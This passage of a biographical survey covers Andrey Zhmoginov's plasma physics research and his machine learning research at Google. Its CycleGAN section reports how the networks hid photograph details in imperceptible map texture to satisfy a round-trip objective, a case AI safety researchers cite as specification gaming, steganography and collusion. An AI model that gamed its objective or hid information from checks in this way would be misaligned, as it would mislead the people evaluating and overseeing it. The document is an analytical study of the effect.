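# Andrey Zhmoginov: from plasma physics to machine learning research at Google

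## Education and physics research, 2001 to 2015

Andrey Zhmoginov is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and works on neural networks. Zhmoginov previously worked in plasma physics, the study of gases so hot that their atoms break up into charged particles. From 2001 to 2003 Zhmoginov was a student researcher in a joint project of Intel and the University of Nizhny Novgorod in Russia. Zhmoginov did graduate research at Princeton University from 2005 to 2011 under Nathaniel Fisch, a theorist of waves in plasmas, and interned at Intel's Nizhny Novgorod office in 2006 and 2007. From 2012 to 2015 Zhmoginov was a postdoctoral scholar with the physicist Jonathan Wurtele at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhmoginov joined Google Research in 2015 and moved to Google DeepMind in 2024.

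The earliest entry in Zhmoginov's *Full List of Publications* is a 2005 paper with G. M. Fraiman on how intense laser light produces harmonics (light at multiples of the laser's frequency) in a plasma. Zhmoginov received a doctorate from Princeton in 2012, according to the list of former students in Fisch's curriculum vitae.

The doctoral thesis, *Resonant Wave-Particle Manipulation Techniques*, is about steering charged particles with weak electromagnetic waves. A weak wave normally has little effect on a particle, because it pushes forwards about as often as backwards. But when the particle's motion keeps step with the wave, which is called resonance, the pushes come at the same point in every cycle and add up. Particles move regularly where resonances lie far apart in phase space (the space of all possible positions and velocities), and effectively at random where resonances overlap. Zhmoginov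 studied alpha channelling, which relies on the random motion, and the negative-mass effect, which relies on the regular motion.

### Alpha channelling

A reactor that fuses deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, makes a neutron and a helium nucleus in each reaction. The helium nucleus, or alpha particle, starts with 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV), almost 20% of the energy released, while the fuel around it is at roughly ten or twenty thousand electronvolts. Without intervention, the alpha particle slows down over about a second, mostly by hitting electrons, which can radiate the energy away before it reaches the fuel. The spent alpha particles also stay behind as ash and take up room that fuel could occupy. In 1992 Fisch and J. M. Rax proposed using radio waves to take the energy out of the alpha particles quickly and push them out of the reactor at the same time. Their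 proposal was for tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped reactors that dominate fusion research. Zhmoginov's task was to find out whether the idea could work in a mirror machine.

A mirror machine is a straight tube of magnetic field that grows stronger towards both ends. Particles spiral around the field lines, and most bounce back when they reach the stronger field. Those moving too directly along the tube escape, and physicists call the set of velocities at which this happens the loss cone. The aim is to move alpha particles into the loss cone and have them arrive with as little energy as possible.

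Zhmoginov and Fisch (2012), in *Applying alpha-channeling to mirror machines*, describe the mechanism. It begins with selection. If a particle circles the field at frequency Ω and moves along it at speed v, a wave of frequency ω resonates with it only when

ω − ℓΩ − kv = 0,

where k is the wave number along the field and ℓ is a whole number. This fixes a single resonant speed, (ω − ℓΩ)/k. The designer picks the wave so that this speed lies well above the typical speed of fuel ions, which the wave then leaves alone, and well below the speed of a new alpha particle. A new alpha particle still qualifies if most of its motion is around the field rather than along it.

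Each time a resonant alpha particle passes through the wave it gains or loses a little energy, and over many passes its energy follows a random walk. The walk is not free, however. A given change in energy comes with a fixed change in position, so the particle can only wander along one line, its diffusion path. With a wave that travels around the axis in the right direction, a particle moves outwards as it cools and inwards as it heats up. The path also has a simple form when drawn in terms of the particle's energy at the middle of the machine:

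(energy along the field) = (B/B₀ − 1) × (energy across the field) + ½mu²,

where B is the field strength at the wave, B₀ is the strength at the middle, m is the particle's mass and u is the resonant speed. Waves placed at different points along the tube give lines of different slope, which between them catch alpha particles moving at many different angles. All of the lines run down to the same low-energy corner of the loss cone.

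The random walk has no preferred direction, but it cools the particles because they can leave the path only at the bottom, and those that leave do not return. At the top, the designer arranges a barrier, either by ending the wave region at a certain radius or by using the fact that the wave's effect on a particle vanishes at certain energies. Particles therefore drain out at the bottom, and the energy each one has lost goes into the wave. Finally, the wave gives that energy to the fuel ions through a resonance with them elsewhere in the machine.

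In *Simulation of α-channeling in mirror machines* (2008), Zhmoginov and Fisch followed alpha particles through eight wave regions in a machine with a field of 2 tesla at the middle. In the best case, about 80% of the resonant particles left within 300 milliseconds, with an average of 0.55 MeV remaining of their original 3.5 MeV. Slowing down by collisions would take them about a second. The results are slightly worse when the alpha particles that the waves miss are included. In the 2012 review, Zhmoginov and Fisch put the optimum at 80% of all trapped alpha particles extracted and 75% of their energy transferred, or about 60% of the total. They also cite an estimate that removing the ash would by itself raise the fusion reactivity of a simple mirror machine by a factor of 2.8.

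The 60% figure comes from a simulation in which the waves could be chosen freely. A real plasma supports only certain waves, so much of the remaining work went into finding suitable ones. Zhmoginov described this research in an invited conference talk in 2011, *Alpha-channeling in mirror machines*. The researchers first identified the ideal wave parameters, then searched systematically for waves close to them, and then checked the results against several machine designs. They found candidates, including the fast Alfvén wave, in which the magnetic field and the plasma oscillate together. But these waves are sensitive to fluctuations in the field, and some never reach the centre of the machine, where alpha particles are densest.

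Transferring the energy to the fuel was even harder, because one wave had to resonate with both the alpha particles and the fuel. In *Channeling of Fusion Alpha-Particle Power Using Minority Ion Catalysis*, Zhmoginov and Fisch (2011) proposed injecting a small amount of another element into the plasma to absorb the wave's energy and transfer it to the fuel through ordinary collisions. They chose neon-22. A neon-22 nucleus circles the magnetic field about 10% more slowly than an alpha particle does, but a wave tuned to the neon can still resonate with alpha particles because their high speed shifts the frequency they experience. Deuterium circles at the same rate as an alpha particle but moves too slowly for this shift to matter, so it does not resonate with the wave.

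The wave's intensity has to fall within a window. If the wave is too weak, the alpha particles slow down before it can extract them, and if it is too strong, it heats the neon towards 1 MeV, where the neon starts giving its energy to electrons, which defeats the purpose. Zhmoginov and Fisch set the upper limit at the intensity where the fuel still received about five times as much energy from the neon as the electrons did. Extracting the alpha particles took 43% of that intensity, so the window exists. Some neon also escapes and carries energy away with it. At twice the extraction intensity (86% of the upper limit), the neon delivered 5.5 times as much energy to the plasma as was lost in this way. The rarer isotope neon-21 did less well, because at the intensity needed for extraction, the fuel was close to heating the neon instead of being heated by it.

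All of this work is theory and simulation. A full test needs plenty of alpha particles from fusion, although Zhmoginov and Fisch pointed out that an existing laboratory plasma device could test parts of the mechanism with injected ions. In *The alpha channeling effect*, a 2015 summary, Fisch still called the effect speculative but said its potential benefit for economical fusion was immense.

The second half of the thesis concerns the negative-mass effect, which can occur when a charged particle moves in a steady magnetic field with a circularly polarised wave travelling along it. Near resonance, the particle locks into step with the wave. A slow push along the field then changes the particle's speed and so how close it is to resonance, which changes the energy of its circling. As a result, some particles accelerate, on average, against the push, as if their mass along the field were negative.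 In *A Hamiltonian model of dissipative wave-particle interactions and the negative-mass effect*, Zhmoginov, Dodin and Fisch (2011) found that the effect persists even when the circling particle loses energy by radiating. Negative-mass particles cool steadily and amplify the wave as they do so, while some positive-mass particles heat up by absorbing energy from the wave. The timescale is about 2.6 seconds for an electron in a field of 1 tesla and grows with the cube of the particle's mass, so the process is slow for anything heavier than an electron.

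### Antihydrogen at Berkeley

Wurtele's group belonged to ALPHA, a collaboration at the European physics laboratory CERN that makes and traps antihydrogen. An atom of antihydrogen, the antimatter counterpart of hydrogen, is a positron bound to an antiproton. It has no net charge but is very slightly magnetic, so ALPHA confines it with magnetic fields from an eight-pole magnet around the sides and a "mirror" coil at each end. In *Advanced Accelerator Concepts*, a report to the US Department of Energy, Wurtele and Fajans write that the collaboration trapped its first 38 atoms in 2010 and soon held some of them for a thousand seconds. Physicists want to compare antihydrogen with hydrogen because any difference in behaviour would contradict basic physical theory and might help explain why the universe contains so little antimatter.

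Antimatter might differ from matter in how it responds to gravity. Nobody had directly measured whether it falls at the same rate as matter, or whether it falls at all. The ratio of an anti-atom's gravitational mass to its inertial mass, called F, is 1 if antimatter falls as matter does and negative if it falls upwards. ALPHA's first attempt to measure F, published with Zhmoginov as a co-author, excluded only values above 110 and below −65. ATRAP, another CERN experiment, had reported in 2012 that F was below 200, based on observing anti-atoms escape as the sideways confinement of a vertical trap was switched off.

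Zhmoginov, Charman and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear dynamics of antihydrogen in magnetostatic traps*, argued that ATRAP's limit did not follow from the method it appeared to have used. If gravity were 200 times stronger than normal for antihydrogen, it would noticeably lower the barrier at the bottom of the trap, and anti-atoms with enough energy to clear it should leak out there. This inference holds only if each anti-atom freely shares its energy between vertical and sideways motion. Otherwise, an anti-atom with enough total energy to escape can keep most of it in sideways motion and never clear the barrier. The thesis drew the same distinction between regular and random motion for a different machine.

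The simulations suggested that the motion was regular. Zhmoginov and colleagues started 6,000 anti-atoms with enough energy to escape, set F to 200, and followed them for a thousand seconds, long enough for about 200,000 vertical bounces. More than a quarter were still in the trap at the end, and about 90% of those that escaped did so within the first hundredth of a second. A second simulation, with 64,000 anti-atoms, reproduced the switching-off of the side field. In the relevant time window, about 3% escaped with normal gravity and 2.5% with gravity 200 times stronger. By the group's reading, ATRAP had seen roughly four annihilations in that window, when cosmic rays alone should have produced five. Distinguishing the two cases would have required at least a hundred times as many annihilations. Zhmoginov and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism rests on a reconstruction of ATRAP's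 procedure, which ATRAP had described only briefly.

They also proposed a better method, which was to keep the side field on and slowly lower the fields of the two end coils. If antihydrogen falls, gravity makes the bottom barrier slightly lower than the top one, so most of the anti-atoms should leave through the bottom. In an idealised field, slowing the process makes the separation as clean as one likes. In a realistic field, some of the motion is random, so a fraction of the anti-atoms always escapes through the top, and taking longer than about half a second improves the separation little. Even so, 500 annihilations would be enough to tell with 95% confidence whether antihydrogen falls or rises. In 2023, ALPHA reported that antihydrogen released from a vertical trap falls towards the Earth with an acceleration consistent with that of ordinary matter.

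A more precise measurement would need a different instrument. Hamilton, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2013), in *Antimatter interferometry for gravity measurements*, a design that appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2014, proposed an atom interferometer for antihydrogen. Anti-atoms drift upwards out of a trap, like water in a fountain, and meet three laser pulses separated by a time T. The first pulse splits each anti-atom's quantum wave in two, the second turns the two parts back towards each other, and the third recombines them. Gravity shifts one part relative to the other by a phase

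φ = kgT²,

where g is the acceleration of free fall and k depends on the laser's wavelength. With an infrared laser and T of one millisecond, φ comes to about 116 radians, or some 18 full cycles, and counting the anti-atoms that leave upwards and downwards reveals it.

Interferometers usually use a laser tuned to the atom, but available lasers at hydrogen's main wavelength are too weak. The design instead uses a powerful laser far from any resonance, which works on almost any kind of atom. Because the trap caught only about four anti-atoms an hour, the design keeps those that miss the laser in the magnetic field so that they can be used on a later attempt. Hamilton and colleagues expected an initial accuracy better than 1%. Reaching parts per million would require a T of 20 milliseconds and a magnetic field 300 times smoother, which they call a major challenge. Wurtele's talk *Cooling and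 Phase Space Manipulation of Nonneutral Plasmas for Antihydrogen Synthesis*, which credits Zhmoginov with the simulation of the fountain, put the interferometer in "the far future".

The third question was whether antihydrogen is really neutral. Ordinary atoms are neutral to about one part in 10²¹ of the elementary charge e, but the techniques behind that figure do not work on a few trapped anti-atoms. A small group including Zhmoginov suggested a method in 2014 that once more uses a random walk in energy. Suppose an anti-atom has a tiny charge Qe. Switch the voltages around the trap at random, N times, by an amount V. Each switch adds or removes a little energy, and after N of them the anti-atom has typically gained about QeV√N. If that exceeds the depth of the trap, U, it escapes. If the anti-atoms stay, then, as Wurtele sets out,

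Q ≤ U/(eV√N).

The trap is only about 40 millionths of an electronvolt deep, which makes the test sensitive. A hundred thousand switches of 100 volts would eject an anti-atom whose charge was just over a billionth of e.

Ahmadi, Baquero-Ruiz and colleagues carried out the experiment at ALPHA and published it in *Nature* as *An improved limit on the charge of antihydrogen from stochastic acceleration* (2016). From about 1,000 trapped anti-atoms, they found that any charge must be smaller than 0.71 billionths of e (at one standard deviation). This limit was 20 times tighter than the previous one, which came from looking for anti-atoms deflected by a steady electric field. It was still much weaker than the one part in 10¹² that Wurtele's talk had described as possible with the method. The paper lists its 49 authors alphabetically, with Zhmoginov last, so the order doesn't show who did what.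 The 2014 proposal, which has eight authors, is a better guide to Zhmoginov's part.

Zhmoginov published some physics research after moving to Google. A 2017 paper with Ilya Dodin and Daniel Ruiz covers the mathematics of waves that lose energy. It probably grew out of earlier work, since *Variational Methods in Modeling Plasma Waves* (Dodin, 2014) names Zhmoginov as a collaborator. A 2023 paper with Wurtele, Joel Fajans and others models how a rotating electric field compresses a cloud of electrons. Almost all the other publications listed after 2016 are about neural networks.

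### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one set of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. The calculation contains thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and what the network does depends on their values. The weights are learned through training, which starts from random values, runs the network on examples, and measures the error with a single number, the loss L.

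The standard way to reduce the loss is gradient descent. For each weight w, one works out how much L would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

new w = old w − η × (rate of change of L with w).

The step size η is the learning rate. Training repeats this step for all the weights at once, often millions of times. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

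A convolutional network, the usual design for images when Zhmoginov joined Google, passes small filters over the picture. A filter might be a three-by-three grid of weights that responds to a vertical edge. Because an edge looks the same wherever it occurs, the network can apply the same nine weights at every position, and so it needs far fewer weights overall. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones and respond to larger patterns.

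A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, which the network represents as a list of numbers. Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes three more lists from each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token it can draw on, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results to get a match score. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that sum to one, and the network updates the token with a mixture of the values in those proportions. In "The dog lost its collar", for example, the token for "its" might draw mostly on "dog".

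Large transformers can also do something that looks like learning without any training. If the input contains several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, a language model will usually output the French for it, even though the task isn't stated in the input. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it has to infer the task from the examples as it processes them, and it retains nothing once they are gone from the input.

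## Image networks at Google and the collaboration with Mark Sandler and Max Vladymyrov, 2015 to 2021

Zhmoginov has done nearly all of his machine learning research with Mark Sandler, and from 2021 much of it with Max Vladymyrov as well. The *Full List of Publications*, which stops at 2024, includes 20 machine learning papers. Sandler co-wrote 18 of them, starting in 2016, and Vladymyrov co-wrote eight, starting with a 2021 paper on learned update rules. All three researchers are authors on seven of the papers.

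Sandler is a Google researcher and first author on MobileNetV2, the image network described below. Vladymyrov, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, earned a doctorate at the University of California, Merced, on ways of summarising data with very many measurements per item, and then spent two years at Yahoo Labs. Vladymyrov's website lists three more papers with Zhmoginov and Sandler, from 2024 and 2025, that are missing from Zhmoginov's list.

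### MobileNetV2

In the mid-2010s, the most accurate image networks needed more computation and memory than a phone could spare. Running a network on the phone gives faster results and lets the photograph stay on the device. *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network designed for this purpose. Zhmoginov was one of its five authors.

The amount of computation a convolutional network needs depends mostly on its channels. At each position in the picture, a layer holds one number for each filter, and the numbers from one filter form a channel. An ordinary layer with three-by-three filters computes every output channel from every input channel at nine neighbouring positions, so with d input channels and d′ output channels it needs 9 × d × d′ weights. The earlier MobileNetV1 instead applied a single three-by-three filter to each channel separately, then mixed the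 channels at each position. This takes d × (9 + d′) weights and cuts the computation by a factor of eight or nine, with a small loss of accuracy.

MobileNetV2 keeps the split between filtering and mixing, but also changes the number of channels within each block. Its building block, the inverted residual, takes a narrow layer of, for example, 24 channels, expands it to 144 by mixing, filters each channel separately, and then compresses the result back to 24. A shortcut adds the block's input to its output, which helps the training signal reach the early layers. The block is called "inverted" because the shortcuts in earlier residual networks connected wide layers, with narrower ones in between.

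The three steps of this block need

24 × 144 + 9 × 144 + 144 × 24 = 3,456 + 1,296 + 3,456 = 8,208 weights.

An ordinary three-by-three layer with 144 channels in and out needs 9 × 144 × 144 = 186,624, about 23 times the block's total. A split layer of the MobileNetV1 kind at the same width would need 22,032. These comparisons assume that 144 channels are wanted. An ordinary layer that stayed at 24 would need only 5,184. The block filters in a wide layer while keeping its total close to that of a narrow one.

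Layers that only multiply and add can be merged into one, so networks put a simple nonlinear step between them, usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. MobileNetV2 applies a version of ReLU after expanding and after filtering, but not after compressing. ReLU destroys information, because −1 and −5 both become 0. This does little harm in a wide layer, where other channels probably carry the same information, but a narrow layer lacks that redundancy.

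Sandler and colleagues illustrated this with a spiral drawn on a plane. They converted its points to n channels with random weights, applied ReLU, and converted them back. With two or three channels, parts of the spiral collapsed onto one another, while with 15 to 30 its points stayed distinct. They also argued mathematically that a wide enough layer almost certainly preserves the information, but the argument covers only the random weights that a network has before training. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which performance fell by several percent when they put the nonlinearity back into the narrow layers. It fell even though the network with the extra nonlinearity is in principle more powerful, because it could learn to keep its numbers in the range that ReLU leaves unchanged.

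The narrow layers also save working memory. Because the middle step treats each channel separately, a phone can compute the wide layer a few channels at a time and add up the results, without storing the whole layer. According to the paper, MobileNetV2 stores at most 400 kilobytes of intermediate results at once, against 1,600 for MobileNetV1. Cutting the work into very small pieces slows the processor down, so Sandler and colleagues recommended using two to five pieces.

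They tested the network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy here is the share of test images for which the network's top prediction is correct. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition.

| Network | Accuracy | Weights | Multiply-adds | Time on a Pixel 1 phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 70.6% | 4.2 million | 575 million | 113 ms |
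| ShuffleNet (1.5) | 71.5% | 3.4 million | 292 million | not given |
| NASNet-A | 74.0% | 5.3 million | 564 million | 183 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 3.4 million | 300 million | 75 ms |
| MobileNetV2, 1.4 times as wide | 74.7% | 6.9 million | 585 million | 143 ms |

MobileNetV2 is a large improvement over MobileNetV1, with better accuracy for about half the computation. It is only half a percentage point more accurate than ShuffleNet, a rival design for phones, with nearly the same amount of computation. The wider version of MobileNetV2 is more accurate and faster than NASNet-A, a network found by an automated search over designs.

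To detect objects in images, Sandler and colleagues combined MobileNetV2 with SSDLite, a slimmed-down version of an existing detector. The combination scored 22.1 on the standard COCO test, against 21.6 for the popular detector YOLOv2, with about a twentieth of the computation and a tenth of the weights. A larger version of the detector SSDLite is based on scored 26.8, but needed more than a hundred times as much computation as MobileNetV2 with SSDLite.

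These scores have since been surpassed. By 2021 BasisNet, one of the two machine learning papers on Zhmoginov's list that Sandler did not co-author, had reached 80.3% on ImageNet with 290 million multiply-adds. According to the abstract on Google's *Andrey Zhmoginov* page, it uses a small network to preview each image and then assembles a specialist network for that image, based on MobileNetV3, the successor to MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 remained in use as a ready-made component. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) attributes its good reception to its ease of implementation and its good performance on other datasets. *Defect Analysis of 3D Printed Cylinder Object Using Transfer Learning Approaches* (2023) is typical of later uses, adapting an existing network to a narrow industrial task.

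### Reusing a trained network

A phone that runs dozens of such tasks would normally have to store a separate network for each. *K for the Price of 1* (Mudrakarta, Sandler and colleagues, 2018), which Zhmoginov co-authored and which appeared at a conference in 2019, proposed storing one network and a small "patch" for each task. The patch consists mainly of two numbers per channel, one to multiply by and one to add, and comes to about 1% of MobileNetV2's weights. In the most ambitious test, the researchers turned an object detector into a 1,000-class image classifier while keeping 98% of the weights in the part that processes the image (the abstract on Google's page gives "more than 95%"). The 98% excludes the new final layer, which has 1.3 million weights. Training only that layer gave 29.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and adding the patch raised this to 47.8%. Retraining everything gave 71.8%,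 so reusing the weights lowered accuracy considerably. The method did much better when the tasks shared a network from the start. One network trained on both ImageNet and a collection of scenes scored 70.2% and 54.3%, compared with 71.8% and 54.2% for two separate networks, and used about a third fewer weights in total.

Mudrakarta and colleagues explain why such small changes can matter. If a network's early layers map two different kinds of image to the same numbers, no final layer can tell them apart. Changing a few multipliers and offsets in earlier layers can separate them. A 2021 paper by Zhmoginov, Dina Bashkirova and Sandler described a different approach to reuse, in which a network of interchangeable blocks could be adapted to a new task by reordering its blocks.

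### Information hidden in images

Zhmoginov's first machine learning paper, *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2016), is about how much of a face can be recovered from the output of a face-recognition network. The network, FaceNet, reduces a photograph to 128 numbers, called an embedding, which are similar for different photographs of the same person. Zhmoginov and Sandler held FaceNet's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust an image's pixels until its embedding matched the target. Many images that look nothing like a face also match, so they added a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and a "guiding image" to set the pose. They also trained a second network to produce the face in one pass instead of hundreds or thousands of steps. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the second network's faces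 scored 0.75 to 0.83 against their targets, while two real photographs of one person typically score about 0.6. These scores measure resemblance as FaceNet computes it. Zhmoginov and Sandler used pictures of famous people to show resemblance to a human eye, and when the guiding face differed in sex or nationality from the target, its features could dominate the result. Whether faces can be recovered matters to anyone who stores embeddings in place of photographs, and later papers on the problem, including *Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (2020), cite this one.

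Adjusting an input by gradient descent was also one of the tools in Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. CycleGAN, which other researchers had introduced earlier that year, learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched pairs to learn from. Here the two kinds were aerial photographs and street maps, about 1,000 of each. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Training imposes two demands. The outputs must look real to two further networks, the discriminators, which learn to tell generated pictures from genuine ones. And a round trip must return the original picture, which means making

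‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

as small as possible, where ‖ ‖ measures the difference between two images. The hope is that F will learn to draw a building where the photograph shows a building, and G the reverse.

The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. In one original photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every photograph, and with other kinds of picture too. When they increased the local contrast in the generated maps, areas that had looked blank showed a fine texture that genuine maps did not have.

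To test whether G depended on this texture, they added noise to the maps. Pixel-by-pixel noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, varying over two pixels or more, had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in the faint texture rather than in the visible map.

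In another test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a photograph of a grass field, in one place and then in another, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees, so the code had some order. But a change that produced a tree in one map did not reliably do so in a different map, and the change extended far beyond the tree's location.

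Finally, they picked a target photograph and an unrelated map, and used gradient descent to alter the map until G produced the target. The altered map looked unchanged. This is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network produce a chosen output. As training went on, smaller changes were enough, so G was becoming easier to manipulate.

The training goal explains all of this. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. A faithful map therefore lacks the information needed to rebuild the photograph, but the round-trip requirement penalises every missing detail. The other requirement is only that the discriminator accept the map as real. A map with the missing details written in faint texture meets both requirements, and gradient descent moves F towards writing such texture and G towards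 reading it. In effect, training searches for adversarial examples that F can produce against G, while also changing G to make them work.

Chu and colleagues concluded that the round-trip demand leaves CycleGAN especially open to attack and should be modified in serious applications. They planned to test one remedy, giving the map an extra channel to hold the surplus information openly. They also expected that preventing the hiding might produce better translations, and advised caution with any training goal that passes one network's output through another. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* puts the word "cheat" in quotation marks and makes no claim about the goals of AI systems, although it appeared at a workshop called "Machine Deception". *StegoGAN* (2024) continues the engineering work and deliberately uses the hiding effect to stop translated images from acquiring objects that were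 never in the original.

AI safety researchers have taken the result as evidence of a broader problem. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, includes it in a public list of examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Steganography and the CycleGAN*, a 2022 talk posted on the AI Alignment Forum, presents the case as a small, well-documented example of misalignment, and suggests looking for other training tasks that are impossible to do honestly.

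*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Krakovna, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, from exploited loopholes to useful discoveries. It describes the hidden texture both as a loophole and as collusion between the networks. The first description follows directly from the experiments. The finding that G became easier to steer gives the second some support, but F and G share one round-trip objective, so they are trained to cooperate. The collection also refers to a "full-resolution blueprint" inside the map, which is more than the 2017 experiments established, since Chu and colleagues never measured how much of each photograph the texture held.

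## Networks that learn from examples in their input, 2021 to 2023

From 2021 to 2023, Zhmoginov, Sandler, Vladymyrov and others studied systems that acquire a learning procedure through training. By contrast, people designed gradient descent, which runs outside the network it trains. The systems they studied use a form of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

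### A learned replacement for backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to find how each weight affects the error, passes an error signal from the output back through the layers. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the forward signal at one end of the connection and the error signal at the other. In *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021) replaced this rule with a learned one.

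Sandler and colleagues treated each neuron as holding two or more numbers, with a small set of constants governing how the numbers mix in the forward pass, in the backward pass and when a weight changes. In the simplest version, one choice of constants gives ordinary backpropagation. They learned the constants through training and called the set a genome, which every neuron and connection in a network shares.

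The search for a genome has two loops. In the inner loop, a candidate genome trains a fresh network for a few dozen steps. The outer loop tests that network on new examples and adjusts the genome to improve the result. Most searches used gradient descent in the outer loop, but the finished genome trains networks without computing any gradient. The correct answer enters the last layer as 1 for the right class and −1 for the others.

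A learned rule is not, in general, gradient descent on some unknown loss. If it were, the effect of weight A on the change in weight B would equal the effect of weight B on the change in weight A, but the two effects differed in a small network with 204 weights. This test does not rule out a looser equivalence to gradient descent under a different measure of distance between sets of weights.

A genome found on shrunken pictures of handwritten digits also trained networks to recognise letters and items of clothing. At first it trained them much faster than gradient descent, but the search covered only 50 steps, and by about 100 steps gradient descent had caught up and was still improving. Genomes found on two-layer networks diverged when they trained four-layer ones, but a genome found on four-layer networks worked on networks with one to ten layers.

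### HyperTransformer

Few-shot learning means learning a task, such as telling new classes of images apart, from a handful of labelled examples. MAML, a well-known method, looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent give a good network for any task in a given family. Everything learned about the family has to fit into those starting weights, and a very small network has few of them.

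In *HyperTransformer* (2022), Zhmoginov, Sandler and Vladymyrov used a transformer to generate the weights of a smaller convolutional network from a task's labelled images. Zhmoginov later applied the idea of generating weights to language models in *Contextually Guided Transformers*.

Each labelled image becomes a token that combines a summary of the image, a summary of the input it would give the layer being built, and a code for its class. The transformer also receives blank tokens, one for each slice of the weights it must produce, such as the weights of a single filter. Attention passes information from the image tokens to the blank tokens, whose final contents are the new weights. The transformer builds the layers one at a time, because the images must pass through the first layer before it can build the second. During training, the finished network classifies further images from the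 same task, and gradient descent adjusts the transformer to reduce the errors. Once trained, the transformer generates weights for a new task without gradient descent.

In the main experiments, the transformer generated only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. The other layers were the same for every task. The table gives accuracy with one labelled image per class. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, used here 20 classes at a time, and tieredImageNet contains photographs, used five classes at a time. MAML++ is an improved version of MAML, and RFS relies on one good set of features for all tasks.

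| Channels in the small network | Omniglot, MAML++ | Omniglot, HyperTransformer | tieredImageNet, RFS | tieredImageNet, HyperTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.4% | 87.2% | 44.1% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 51.9% |
| 32 | 95.6% | 95.5% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| 48 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| 64 | 97.7% | 96.2% | 56.8% | 56.3% |

HyperTransformer leads by five or six points in the smallest networks. The lead disappears once the networks reach 32 channels on Omniglot and 64 on tieredImageNet. This fits the argument about MAML, since larger networks have room for more knowledge.

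On Omniglot, networks with 4 or 6 channels improved as the transformer generated more of their layers, but from 8 channels upwards, generating the last layer alone was enough. A network of that size can presumably hold features that serve every task, so only the final classification has to change. Zhmoginov and colleagues expected the threshold to depend on how varied and complex the tasks are. They found one exception among the larger networks, a shallow 16-channel network with very large filters, which gained about a point when the transformer generated more than one of its filter layers.

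The transformer can also use unlabelled images, marked with a special code in place of a class. Adding four unlabelled images per class raised accuracy on tieredImageNet from 56.0% to 59.9% with two transformer layers, but only to 56.6% with one. A plausible reason is that the first layer can copy labels onto similar unlabelled images, and the second can then average all the images that share a label.

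That averaging is closely related to gradient descent. Suppose the last layer starts with no preference among C classes. One gradient step on the usual classification loss then changes the weights for class c by

(γ/n) × Σ (y − 1/C) × e,

where the sum runs over the n labelled images, e is an image's list of features, y is 1 if the image belongs to class c and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. The first part adds up the features of the images in class c, and the second subtracts a share of the features of all the images. Two attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run side by side) can compute one part each, so a single layer can carry out the step. In a trained one-layer model, the weights for each class drew on every image except those in the class. Averaging the other classes and reversing the sign gives much the same result, and Zhmoginov and colleagues suspected that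 the model did something like this.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

HyperTransformer produces explicit weights for a second network. A language model that picks up a task from its prompt has no second network, and it was unclear what it does instead. Johannes von Oswald, of ETH Zürich and Google, and six coauthors, including Niklasson, Zhmoginov and Vladymyrov, proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that the transformer carries out gradient descent on its own tokens as it processes them.

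The simplest case has N examples, each an input x and a target y, and a predictor with one weight, w, whose output is wx. The squared-error loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and a gradient step with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

A transformer cannot take this step directly, because the layers only change tokens. But the error on example j after the step is

(w + Δw)xⱼ − yⱼ = wxⱼ − (yⱼ − Δwxⱼ),

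so keeping w and subtracting Δwxⱼ from the target has the same effect.

An attention layer can do this subtraction if each token holds a pair (x, y). The layer has to use linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax and works with the raw match scores. Let each token's key and query be its x, let its value be the current error wx − y, and let the layer multiply the total by η/N. It then adds to the y of token j

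(η/N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢxⱼ = −Δwxⱼ,

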